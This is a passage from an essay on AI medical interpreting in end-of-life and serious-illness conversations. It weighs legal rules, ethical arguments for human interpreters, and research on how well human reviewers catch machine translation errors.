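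Another California bill, AB 1242, would have gone further by effectively banning the use of AI alone as a qualified interpreter. The text on GovBuddy's tracking page, *AB 1242*, excludes AI from the definition of a qualified interpreter unless a person reviews and corrects its output before it reaches the listener. For live speech, that person would have to follow the whole conversation in both languages and approve each sentence, and could have interpreted it themselves in the same time.

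The bill did not pass. A Senate committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*, and the two-year session has since ended, so its supporters would have to start again. The bill would have had little direct effect on hospitals anyway, because its definitions applied only to a part of the law about the state's health and human services agency.

### Other countries

Other health systems rely more on guidance and less on detailed civil rights rules. NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting in primary care advised against automated online translation because nobody could guarantee its quality. The guidance predates current language models.

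In Australia, Victoria's language services policy calls for professional interpreters when people have to make significant decisions about their lives or need essential information. A conversation about incurable cancer meets both tests. Monash Health, also in Victoria, makes a similar distinction in its AI trial.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the technology, not the patient's right to an interpreter. It imposes strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes software for triaging emergency patients but not medical interpreting. A separate provision requires AI systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. It probably is obvious when the interpreter is an app on a tablet, but may not be when it is a lifelike voice on the telephone. The Act itself doesn't give patients the right to have a human take over from an interpreting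 app.

### What a hospital can get wrong while obeying the law

The American regulation accepts a qualified interpreter in the room, on a screen or on the telephone. It sets technical standards for remote services, such as clear sound without lags or irregular pauses, and a video picture large enough to show everyone's face. LingualAI's 9.7-second delay would be unacceptable on a line to a human interpreter, but no equivalent standard applies to apps. A hospital can also meet all these standards by using a telephone interpreter who has never met the patient, can't see them and doesn't know that the call is about dying.

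The rule may even discourage hospitals from keeping the same interpreter with a patient. To protect confidentiality, HHS advised hospitals in its letter to generally find a different interpreter if the interpreter and patient know each other. It was probably thinking of neighbours and friends, but a cautious hospital might also apply the advice to an interpreter who has worked with the patient through months of treatment. The palliative care patients in San Francisco valued this kind of interpreter most.

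The law also doesn't govern how a doctor gives the news. The regulation doesn't require the doctor to brief the interpreter, warn that bad news is coming, or stop talking afterwards. If the doctor uses a euphemism and the interpreter conveys it exactly, both may have complied even though the family still doesn't know that their father is dead. The regulation also doesn't address the moral question of whether patients are owed a human presence for reasons beyond accuracy.

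Reviewing a translated text has similar limits. The translator checks the words against the original but doesn't have to find out whether the patient can read or has understood them. An accurate, reviewed and compliant letter confirming that the cancer has spread could still reach the mother at home before anyone has told her what the scan showed.

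## Does human presence matter if the machine is accurate?

Suppose an interpreting app were as accurate as the best human interpreter. It would convey every word, hedge and change of tone, in every language the hospital needs. It would wait through silences, ask the doctor to explain "comfort measures only", and point out when a patient seems confused. No app has been shown to do all this, but AI is improving quickly. If mistakes were the only reason to want a human interpreter, there would be no reason to want one once an app worked this well.

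Much of the published case against AI interpreting depends on the machine making mistakes. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) imagines software translating a patient's idiom for chest tightness as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", which leads the doctor to put off further tests. An accurate app would avoid this error. Lopez Vera also worries that outside companies will store or reuse what patients say. Accuracy wouldn't prevent that, but a secure system and a strict contract could.

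*Beyond translation*, the 2026 review of AI in medical interpreting, gives several reasons for keeping human interpreters, and all but one depend on accuracy. It sorts communication by risk. Under its scheme, hospitals may use AI for appointment notices after a basic check, and for routine discharge instructions if staff verify the translation. Consent, complex diagnoses and conversations about dying require a professional human interpreter, and hospitals may use AI only to support documentation or review.

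The review's main argument for this rule is that AI may miss emotional tone or change the meaning. It adds that AI can't replace the "relational role" of interpreters, but doesn't explain why a machine that missed nothing would still fall short. It also reports that even imperfect AI often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance.

At least four arguments could fill this gap, but some support stronger conclusions than others. If patients have a *right* to a human interpreter, they can waive it, but a hospital wrongs them by refusing one to save money. If a human interpreter is the *default*, the hospital books one unless the patient chooses otherwise or the hospital has a good reason not to. If wanting a human is only a *preference*, the hospital can weigh it against cost, as it would a request for a private room.

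### Recognition

1. When a patient receives grave news, someone who grasps what it means to them should acknowledge it.
2. A machine can't grasp this, however well it translates.
3. If the doctor and patient share no language, only the interpreter can acknowledge it to the patient directly.
4. So the interpreter should be human.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather defend something close to the second premise in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021). They describe clinical empathy as using one's own emotions to imagine what a particular moment means to a patient. They accept that AI may become good at recognising emotions, but conclude that genuinely empathic AI is impossible because AI has no emotions to guide it and no intention to help. They call the imitation "empathy*" and think it unethical to substitute it for real empathy, because it can deceive patients and may erode the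 expectation that a suffering person should receive real human empathy.

Montemayor and colleagues also cite research in which patients told doctors more, followed treatment better and coped better with a cancer diagnosis when they sensed that the doctor empathised. But they acknowledge that these benefits depend on the patient sensing empathy. The research therefore can't show that a perfect imitation would work less well. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually sets a lower standard, understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI could plausibly meet that standard.

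Even if the second premise is right, the doctor is already there and understands what the news means. Montemayor and colleagues write about machines that take over a clinician's caring work, which an interpreting app doesn't do. *Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes AI that assists clinicians, AI that mediates between them and their patients, and AI that replaces part of their work with patients. Wagner's objections apply mainly to replacement and less to mediation, which is what an interpreting app does.

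Defenders of the argument can reply that without a shared language, the doctor's sympathy reaches the patient only through the interpreter. This means the interpreter has to convey sympathy faithfully, but not feel it. An accurate app would convey it, while a human interpreter may not. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* cites research in which interpreters regularly failed to pass on the openings that patients gave for an empathic response.

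A better reply is that patients don't treat the interpreter only as a channel for the doctor's words. The dying woman in the study by Holdsworth and colleagues said "So I'm dying" to the interpreter, and the interpreter answered "Yes". If the doctor spoke none of her language, only the interpreter understood her as she spoke, whereas with an app nobody would have understood her until the translation came.

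I think that is a real loss, though a much smaller one than if she had heard the news from a machine with no doctor present. A strict interpreter would also have passed her words to the doctor instead of answering them. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that different roles need different kinds of empathy. Therapy patients may need to feel truly cared for, whereas an assistant may only need to help. An interpreter who only relays messages seems closer to the assistant, but the woman who turned to her interpreter for an answer may have wanted more.

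Recognition therefore supports a right to have a human clinician give the news and stay to respond. It supports only a default of using a human interpreter, because many patients will look to the person who speaks their language.

### Responsibility

1. Someone must be able to answer for what a patient hears about dying, which includes explaining it and putting mistakes right.
2. Someone must also be able to stop the conversation if it is doing harm.
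3. A machine can't answer for anything, and neither the doctor nor the patient can judge the translation.
4. So the interpreter should be human.

Accountability may not require a human interpreter, because the hospital can take responsibility for the app's mistakes. It chose the app, and it can keep a recording, apologise and pay compensation. A family would probably find it easier to pursue a claim against the hospital than against a freelance interpreter on the telephone. Doctors already answer for decisions based on blood tests, although they can't personally check the laboratory's machines.

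Wagner distinguishes three things that the third premise treats as one. Responsibility concerns who should act to prevent or repair harm. Accountability concerns who has to justify a decision and bear the consequences. Moral agency is the capacity to respond to reasons and criticism, and to be an appropriate target of blame. An app lacks moral agency, but people at the hospital can still be responsible and accountable for using it. *Beyond translation* says that responsibility for AI translation errors remains unclear. This gap is serious, but a hospital could do much to close it by deciding in advance who answers for the app.

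Accountability afterwards doesn't help a patient while a doctor is saying something cruel. *Interpreting in healthcare* (Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 publications on the ethics of interpreting, describes an interpreter who intervened. A trainee doctor met an elderly man with a severely curved spine and exclaimed, "Wow! This is the worst case I have ever seen." The interpreter asked how the doctor would like that interpreted. After a pause, the doctor asked her to say that he was very happy to meet the patient.

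The interpreter handled this well, but the case supports the argument less than it seems to. An app could also display the question "Do you want me to translate that?" And the patient never learned what the doctor had said about him, so the interpreter's tact protected the doctor too.

An interpreter's discretion can also do harm. Bhalla and colleagues describe another interpreter who told a patient's wife that a good Hispanic, Christian woman obeys her husband. In *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations*, an Australian interpreter recalls a doctor who bluntly announced a huge kidney tumour and said nothing could be done. The interpreter couldn't bear to repeat this and softened it.

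Many interpreters don't feel able to stop a conversation. A speech pathologist quoted in the same review says an interpreter who is uncomfortable with how a clinician gives information has "got no voice to go, Can you stop?" A nurse might find it easier to interrupt. If the app is accurate, the nurse can follow the whole conversation in English, see the patient's face and suggest a pause.

Patients have a strong claim to a person who is accountable for the conversation and can interrupt it, but that person doesn't have to be the interpreter. A human interpreter is the sensible default until the hospital has given someone else that responsibility.

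### Equality

1. A hospital should treat patients as equals, whatever language they speak.
2. English speakers hear grave news from a person, with no machine in between.
3. If the hospital routinely gives everyone else a machine because it is cheaper, it implies that their worst moments matter less.
4. That is wrong even if the machine is perfectly accurate.
5. So the hospital should provide human interpreters.

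Lopez Vera argues that routinely replacing qualified interpreters with AI "would normalize a lower standard of care" for patients who prefer another language. Much of the evidence for this concerns errors, but if the machine is accurate, its words would be just as good as an interpreter's. The argument then rests on the fourth premise, which concerns what the hospital expresses by choosing AI.

Whether an interpreting app is insulting depends a lot on why the hospital uses it and who gets a human interpreter instead. Coming between a doctor and a patient doesn't by itself make the app insulting, since a hearing aid does that too and nobody takes offence. Patients who use the app still have a human doctor, as English speakers do, and English speakers don't get a human interpreter either. The insult would be much clearer if a hospital booked human interpreters for wealthy patients from abroad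 and gave refugees the app.

The harder problem is that the alternative to AI is often nothing. In the pooled emergency department studies, only 29% of encounters that needed a professional interpreter had one. Suppose the same share applied to 100 families about to hear grave news. The hospital could then choose between these policies:

| Policy | Families with a human interpreter | Families with the app | Families with a relative or nobody |
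|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| AI only where no interpreter is available | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| AI for everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Compared with using AI to fill the gaps, a ban makes up to 71 families worse off and gives nobody a better interpreter. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is hard to defend as a way of respecting people who don't speak English. Lopez Vera deliberately leaves aside whether AI is better than no interpreting, and accepts AI as a supplement when no professional is available. The viewpoint is therefore an argument against using AI for everyone, but gives little support to a complete ban.

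The levelling-down objection doesn't justify replacing the 29 interpreters who would have come. It also assumes the shortage is fixed, but hospitals partly decide how many interpreters to pay for. Once an app fills the gaps, managers may see less reason to hire, and the second policy could gradually turn into the third. If the machine is accurate, they could defend this as fairer, since all 100 families would get the same service. But that equality would come from taking human interpreters away from 29 families, which is levelling down again if those families wanted a person.

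Equality supports a right to a human interpreter, but only relative to what other patients receive. A hospital that can provide human interpreters for some patients shouldn't give others a machine because they are poor or speak a less favoured language. If the hospital can't find an interpreter, equality is no reason for a patient to refuse the app.

### Non-abandonment

1. Nobody should have to face death, their own or a relative's, alone with a device.
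2. Leaving them in that position wrongs them, even if they suffer no further harm.
3. If the interpreter is an app, they may have nobody with them who speaks their language.
4. So a human interpreter should be there.

Interpreters sometimes keep people company. When hospitals restricted visitors during the pandemic, interpreters often did what relatives normally would, such as comforting disoriented patients and explaining what was happening, according to *Impact of the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Pandemic on Medical Interpreters*. Bhalla and colleagues quote an interpreter on a labour ward who touched a woman's head and hands at a difficult moment to give her strength.

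A nurse can keep a family company instead of an interpreter, and an accurate app lets the nurse and the family talk to each other. Human interpreters usually leave when the conversation ends, and telephone interpreters are not in the room.

The case of Ernest Quintana, the California man whose doctor appeared on a robot's screen, suggests that being in the room matters separately from being human. CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) quoted his daughter as saying that such news should come from "a human being and not a machine". The doctor was human, so the family presumably wanted someone at the bedside. By that standard, a doctor who sits beside the patient with an interpreting app does better than a doctor and an interpreter who both appear on screens.

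In *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine*, Krasniansky asks whether giving the news by video wronged Quintana even if the medical advice was sound, and compares such a wrong to a poor bedside manner, which can hurt patients without breaching a doctor's duties. Steve Pantilat, a palliative care specialist in San Francisco, told CBS News that video meetings can be warm and intimate, and that some in-person meetings lack compassion. So giving the news by video doesn't always amount to abandoning the patient, though it may when the patient is frightened and can't hear properly.

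Defenders of the argument could say that a family needs someone they can talk to without a device, perhaps for hours. That is a good reason to find a chaplain, volunteer or relative who speaks the language, but a weaker reason to send an interpreter who will leave after half an hour.

Suppose the mother in the scan case asks to be alone with the doctor and the app, because the interpreter goes to her church and she doesn't want her daughter to hear the result yet. The doctor can agree without abandoning her. She has chosen who is in the room at a time when she controls very little else, and insisting that the interpreter stay would show her less respect.

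The second premise therefore has to be about leaving people alone when they want company. The doctor should still make sure the patient knows that an interpreter is available and that she can change her mind. If she asked to hear the result from the app with no clinician present, the doctor would have more reason to hesitate, because nobody could answer her questions or help if she panicked. Non-abandonment supports a right to human company that the patient can waive, but whether that company is a human interpreter or a nurse with an app is a matter of preference.

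### If only the effects matter

Some people would reject all four arguments and say that human presence matters only through its effects. On this view, patients lose nothing if they understand just as much and feel just as supported with a machine. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, proposes that AI expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare, and points out that AI can simulate empathy without the same biases as humans.

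Patients may accept more from machines than the critics expect. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested a voice-based AI that asked emergency patients five questions about their values. Of 55 patients, 49 completed the conversation and 46 found the system acceptable, and patients reported feeling heard. The AI also once invented medical information, twice got stuck repeating a question, and sometimes responded in ways that didn't fit a patient's emotions. It led the conversation, a bigger role than translating a doctor's words, but it wasn't breaking bad news.

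One way to test the effects-only view is to imagine two patients who hear the same words, understand them equally well and feel equally comforted. One has a human interpreter on the telephone. The other has an app that she believes is human. Many people would say the hospital has wronged the second patient, but that may be because it deceived her. If the hospital instead tells her beforehand that the interpreter is an app and offers her a person, and she says she doesn't mind the app, it is hard to say what the hospital has done wrong.

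I think this shows that much of the intuition against machines is an objection to deception and lack of choice. Montemayor and colleagues similarly concede that it may be acceptable for competent patients to knowingly use an AI that helps them reflect on their feelings, though they object to calling it empathy.

The effects-only view doesn't automatically favour machines, however, because some of the benefits of a human interpreter come outside the conversation with the doctor, when an app on the doctor's tablet wouldn't be present. Bhalla and colleagues describe a patient who told her interpreter, as they walked between appointments, that her husband hit her. The interpreter couldn't tell the clinicians without permission, but the patient eventually gave it and got help.

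Other effects could take years to appear. Wagner fears that as hospitals accept the appearance of care as good enough, staff and patients will gradually expect less real care. A study comparing two groups of patients this year would miss such a decline. But Wagner's fear is a prediction, and an accurate app might also make it easier for doctors to talk to patients they now avoid.

Even when a substitute for human presence helps, it should also be compared with a person. During the pandemic, staff in some intensive care units put a latex glove filled with warm water in the hands of isolated patients. Wagner cites a study in which patients' blood pressure fell and their oxygen levels rose. The researchers didn't compare the glove with a human hand, so the study can't show how much of a hand's benefit the glove provides. Similarly, a family that finds an app comforting when nobody else is available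 might still have been better off with a human interpreter.

### Privacy and the burden on interpreters

Privacy is a strong reason not to force a human interpreter on anyone. Bhalla and colleagues note that some patients may hold back information because they doubt that an interpreter from their own community will keep it secret. Others may feel less judged by a machine. Neither group has a reason to object if the hospital offers a human interpreter and lets them decline.

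Interpreters' distress is a different kind of objection to giving every dying patient a right to a human interpreter, because the patient's consent doesn't remove it. Under such a right, an interpreter would have to voice the news each time. *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations* reviewed 11 studies, in which interpreters described guilt, loneliness and crying. Some refused to work with palliative care patients. In a small British study, interpreters felt an emotional connection from being the first to relay the news and to receive the patient's response.

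The burden can be heavier in small communities. Interpreters in Nunavik sometimes had to tell people they knew personally that they were dying. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* describes how confidentiality agreements then made it difficult for interpreters to seek support from friends, relatives or colleagues. Working remotely doesn't necessarily help. In *Working experiences of remote interpreters in health care settings*, a study from Austria and Germany, 22% of respondents described emotional stress. One said that interpreting by video from home made it hard to feel separate from the client.

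These findings don't show that most interpreters want a machine to take over. Most interpreters in the American survey found end-of-life conversations more stressful than other conversations, but 85% were comfortable interpreting them, and 22% found them more satisfying. Australian interpreters scored moderate or high for satisfaction from helping people, though half handled difficult conversations less than once a month.

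Interpreters' distress also has causes that an app wouldn't remove. In *Community interpreting in Germany*, 36.1% of interpreters reported moderate to severe distress related to their interpreting, but 51.1% reported that level of distress in general. They named factors such as poor pay and unpredictable work, which could both get worse if hospitals replaced interpreters with software.

Hospitals don't usually remove nurses from deathbeds because the work distresses them, and they can support interpreters by briefing them beforehand, talking to them afterwards and making their role clear. In the American survey, 88% of interpreters who felt clear about their role were comfortable with these conversations, compared with 56% of the others. Clarity may not be the cause, since more confident interpreters may also feel clearer about their role, but improving it would cost hospitals little.

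Still, interpreting this kind of news is sometimes too much to ask of a particular person. If the only available interpreter is the dying patient's cousin, or has just lost a parent, a hospital with an accurate app should let that interpreter decline. An unconditional right to a human interpreter would prevent this, which is one reason to make human interpreters a strong default instead. The patient would still have the right to someone in the room who is accountable for what is said, in this case the doctor.

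## Can human review catch the machine's errors?

A professional translator with enough time can turn a poor machine draft into a good translation. But hospitals may also rely on doctors who can't read the patient's language, or on interpreters who hear a mistake at the same time as the patient. These reviewers have a much harder job, and there is less evidence that they can do it.

### Correcting a written draft

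Brewster and colleagues, who found ChatGPT-4o weakest in Armenian and Somali, also tested post-editing. They took 20 passages, averaging 75 words, from doctors' discharge instructions at a children's hospital. In each of six languages, they compared ChatGPT-4o's draft, the same draft corrected by a professional translator, and a translation written from scratch by another professional. The 42 evaluators (12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers) saw the English original but didn't know how each version was produced.

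They preferred the corrected draft in 46.5% of cases and the professional translation in 28.4%. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

| Language | Minutes to correct the draft | Minutes to translate from scratch | Overall quality of corrected draft, compared with professional translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar |
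| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Higher |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Higher |

The Armenian machine drafts were so poor, at 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, that correcting them saved less than two minutes each, a difference that could be due to chance. But the corrected versions scored 3.9, above the 3.6 for professional translations. The Somali drafts were also poor, yet correcting them took only 3.9 minutes each, and linguists rated the results below the professional translations for fluency and adequacy.

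The Somali review may have been too quick, since corrected drafts beat professional translations in exactly the three languages where correction took longest. But Bengali is among those three by only a tenth of a minute, and with six languages the pattern could be a coincidence or reflect the habits of individual translators.

The study was small, with six to eight evaluators per language and one translation company. Agreement between evaluators was only moderate in five of the six languages (0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect). The scores also don't show how many of the machine's errors the translators missed.

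*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care* followed the in-house translators of a Finnish health and social care authority, who accepted only 11% of the AI's Swedish segments and 16% of its English ones without edits. Many of those edits may have been stylistic, so the figures don't show whether the translators caught the dangerous errors.

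Reviewers also need to know the subject. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked 16 language-technology researchers and four translators and linguists to correct French machine translations of research abstracts. The two groups differed significantly, especially in the accuracy of their terminology, and Minder and colleagues stress that subject knowledge matters. The researchers were mostly correcting abstracts of their own papers, so they knew what each sentence should mean. A medical translator who can call the doctor has some of the same advantage.

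### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Suppose a letter to the mother in the scan case says the treatment is no longer helping, and the machine translates this into Spanish as the treatment isn't helping *yet*. A translator who reads the Spanish first finds a normal sentence and may not look closely at the English. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clumsy phrasing lowered readers' trust more than wrong meaning did, although wrong meaning can mislead them more.

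*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

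The experimenters set a trap, so the effect may be smaller in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted only 12 of these errors, about a tenth, in which a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the wrong prediction. Neither experiment involved translation, and none of the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse.

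A second reviewer may find problems in a translation that the first accepted. Seibold and colleagues had all eight of their radiologists check the same 30 machine-translated scan reports. At least one radiologist rated 18 of the translations poor or unusable, but for ten of those, the other seven radiologists found the translation acceptable. Some radiologists were probably just stricter than others, since the group agreed much more about which words to change than about the scores. The mistakes included translating *Mehrsklerosierung*, which describes increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis".

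Time pressure makes people less likely to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks more often when their mental workload is high. A hospital translator may have a queue of discharge papers and a family waiting to go home. At the average pace in Brewster's study, about ten words a minute, correcting a 300-word document would take nearly half an hour. Interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles spend five to ten minutes per patient, which would cover roughly 50 to 100 words at that pace. Familiar templates could explain some of the difference, but if the papers are long and new to the reviewer, a five-minute check would mean approving much of the text without properly reviewing it.

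Software can mark the words most likely to be wrong, though this doesn't reliably save time. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations into Italian and Dutch, some with highlighted words and some without. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, and the highlights covered most of them. No type of highlight made the translators consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of those who used highlights worked more slowly with them than without. The extra time may be worthwhile if they were checking more carefully, but a hurried reviewer might check only the highlighted words.

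### When the reviewer can't read the translation

US law requires a qualified translator to review critical documents, but the only person available at discharge may be a doctor who speaks only English. This doctor can't post-edit a Chinese draft, so the good results with professional translators don't apply. The doctor can only judge the translation indirectly, by having it translated back into English or using software to estimate its quality.

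*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation by Google, and 30 saw ratings from *quality estimation* software, which predicts how reliable a translation is without comparing it with a human translation. The software rated the meaning of each translation as consistent with the original, mostly preserved, or only partly preserved.

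Quality estimation improved the physicians' decisions overall. Their score, which rewarded confident correct decisions and penalised confident wrong ones, rose from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, the score barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics, 94% of physicians with a back-translation correctly withheld the Chinese version, compared with 53% of those with quality estimation. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91% with back-translation made the right decision, compared with 37% with quality estimation.

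The software's ratings explain much of this. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the translations carried at least a moderate risk of harm. Quality estimation rated two of the nine as consistent with the original and five, including both high-risk translations, as mostly preserving the meaning. It gave the lowest rating to only two, one of them life-threatening.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They chose difficult sentences for their study, so the physicians saw an unusually large share of bad translations. Google Translate and quality estimation have both improved since then. Even with a better rating system, though, doctors would still have to decide when to believe it.

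Back-translation can also hide a mistake or add one of its own. If a machine mistranslates "hospice" as *hospicio*, it may well translate *hospicio* back as "hospice", and the doctor will see nothing wrong. *Tú* and *usted* both come back as "you", so the doctor can't tell which one the machine used. And back-translation doesn't help the patient, who gets only the Spanish.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested other aids on 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants judged whether each of 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share. Half of the translations contained errors that mattered. The table shows how often participants were right after receiving help, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

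| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Questions about the text, answered from the original and the back-translation | 76.5% |

Even with the best aid, people misjudged one translation in four. Participants generally found it easier to recognise a good translation than a bad one. The written assessments were also the most likely to make people abandon a correct decision, doing so in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation.

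Knowing a little of the language may not be enough to catch errors. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 museum visitors to use English translations of Spanish messages to find where somebody had lost an object. Visitors with no Spanish didn't notice any type of error, even awkward English. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward phrasing but missed errors of meaning. Only the 36 highly proficient visitors detected every type. Many of the others used a translation because they couldn't assess it, not because they were confident it was right. A doctor who learned some Spanish at school could easily be in the same position.

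Software might at least be able to flag the translations that need professional review. Seibold and colleagues tested this on their 30 shared reports, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one radiologist's objection was enough to require review, the automated methods scored between 0.51 and 0.65, and none was clearly better than chance. When at least two radiologists had to object, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.77. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to test them on its own languages and documents before using them to determine which families receive an unchecked letter.

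### Checking live speech

With live speech, it matters how long a mistake stands before someone corrects it. The table compares four ways of using a human interpreter alongside AI. The times are estimates based on how each arrangement works, not measurements.

| Arrangement | How long a false statement stands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An interpreter monitors the AI throughout | Several seconds, or a sentence or two | The interpreter's attention may lapse |
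| An interpreter is on call | Until someone suspects a mistake and the interpreter joins, or indefinitely | Nobody in the room may notice |
| A translator checks the transcript afterwards | Hours or days | The patient has already acted on it |
| A human interprets and the AI supplies prompts | Seconds if the interpreter notices; a rejected prompt never reaches the patient | The interpreter may trust a wrong prompt |

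Having a human interpreter monitor the conversation is the quickest way to correct an AI interpreter, but it is demanding. The human interpreter has to listen to the doctor and the app, compare them, and stay alert through long stretches in which the app makes no mistakes. If the app waited for the human interpreter's approval before speaking, the patient would never hear an error the interpreter caught. But each exchange would take longer, and the hospital would still be paying an interpreter for the whole conversation.

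An interpreter on call costs less than one who is present throughout. The on-call interpreter could read a transcript to learn what the app has already told the patient, if there is time while the family waits.

A reviewer checking a transcript afterwards also needs the sound recording to know what the doctor said. If the speech recogniser has turned "can't" into "can", the English transcript will contain the mistake and the Spanish translation will match it. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those notes were in one language, and the paper warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

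In the last arrangement, the human does the interpreting. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026) describes Intercall, which shows interpreters a live transcript and translation so that they don't miss names, numbers and unfamiliar terms. More than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use it. Antonyan's account is promotional, and the number of users doesn't show that the on-screen text reduces errors. The text could help an interpreter who may struggle to remember every dose in a list of medicines. It could also introduce automation bias, if an interpreter who half-heard "fifteen" reads out a mistaken "fifty" from the screen.

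A doctor working without an interpreter could have the app show a back-translation before it speaks. This would catch the "can't" error, because the doctor knows the original sentence. But it would slow the conversation and make the doctor read a screen when the patient most needs eye contact. It may suit a few crucial sentences better than a whole conversation.

### Why "he will recover" can't be deleted

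Suppose a doctor in intensive care tells a woman that her husband is not going to recover. The app drops the "not" and translates this as *Se va a recuperar* ("He will recover"). A monitoring interpreter interrupts ten seconds later to correct the error.

By then the woman has heard from the app that her husband will live, and may have turned to tell her children. When the correction comes, she has to take in the worst news of her life just after feeling relieved. She also has to choose between two contradictory statements, and may well hope that the correction is the mistake.

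If the machine drops a "not" while interpreting for a dying patient's relative and nobody notices until the next day, she might go home to sleep and miss his death, or insist on continuing a painful treatment because she believes it is working. A translator who finds the same error in a draft letter can correct it before she reads it.

A correction rate that would be excellent for written drafts may not be good enough for speech. If a monitoring interpreter corrected every false statement within ten seconds, the final record would contain no errors, but the family would still have heard each one.

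### Conditions for real oversight

A reviewer needs to know both languages well, including the relevant medical vocabulary, and the hospital should test this instead of relying on staff's own ratings of their skills. If nobody on duty qualifies, the doctor can use back-translation to look for obvious mistakes, but shouldn't record this check as a human review.

The reviewer also needs enough time to compare the whole translation with the original. A hospital can estimate how long this takes by timing careful reviews in each language separately, since an average across languages would hide differences as large as those between Armenian and Somali. If reviewers regularly finish much faster than the estimate, or approve nearly everything unchanged, managers should find out whether the drafts are good or the checking is poor.

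Finding an error achieves little if the reviewer has no authority to act on it. A translator must be able to hold back a discharge letter even when another patient is waiting for the bed. An interpreter monitoring live speech must be able to mute the app without first persuading the doctor. The interpreter and doctor should agree on this before the conversation, because many interpreters are reluctant to interrupt a clinician.

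Finally, the hospital needs a record of what the doctor said, what the machine produced, and what the reviewer changed. For speech, it should keep the audio as well as the transcript, with the patient's knowledge and her privacy protected. A second translator can then check a sample of reviews for missed errors. Hospitals could also plant known errors, such as a reversed "not", in practice documents that no patient will receive, as Sarti and colleagues did in their study. By counting how many of these errors reviewers miss, the hospital can measure how much protection human review provides.

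## When should a human take over?

Under most published frameworks, a human interprets grave news and a machine handles appointment reminders. The frameworks differ on what staff should do when a conversation is serious but no interpreter has arrived, and on whether patients may choose to hear bad news through an app.

### What the frameworks recommend

The *NEJM Catalyst* study of surgical patients proposed a hybrid model. Paone quotes its advice to choose between AI and remote interpreters by "clinical sensitivity, urgency, and patient preference". According to No Barrier, which made the AI in the study, patients preferred a human for bad news, family meetings, informed consent and discussions about the goals of care. The criteria can conflict. A heart attack is urgent, which favours the AI, but sensitive, which favours the human.

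Haynes sketches a hypothetical framework with three tiers.

| Human interpreter required | AI with human review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Discharge instructions for complex conditions | Scheduling and reminders |
| End-of-life discussions | Preparing for a procedure | Directions around the hospital |
| New cancer diagnosis or prognosis | Routine primary care follow-up | Non-urgent portal messages |
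| Emergency care for stroke, heart attack or sepsis | | Public health education |
| Mental health visits | | |

For a live conversation in the middle tier, "human review" means only that the clinician can quickly reach an interpreter. Nobody checks the translation unless the clinician suspects a problem.

Opalite, one of the start-ups Haynes describes, also sorts conversations into three levels of risk. Under Haynes's tiers, a person would interpret complex or sensitive conversations, but Opalite lets its AI interpret even these while staff or certified interpreters watch and correct it.

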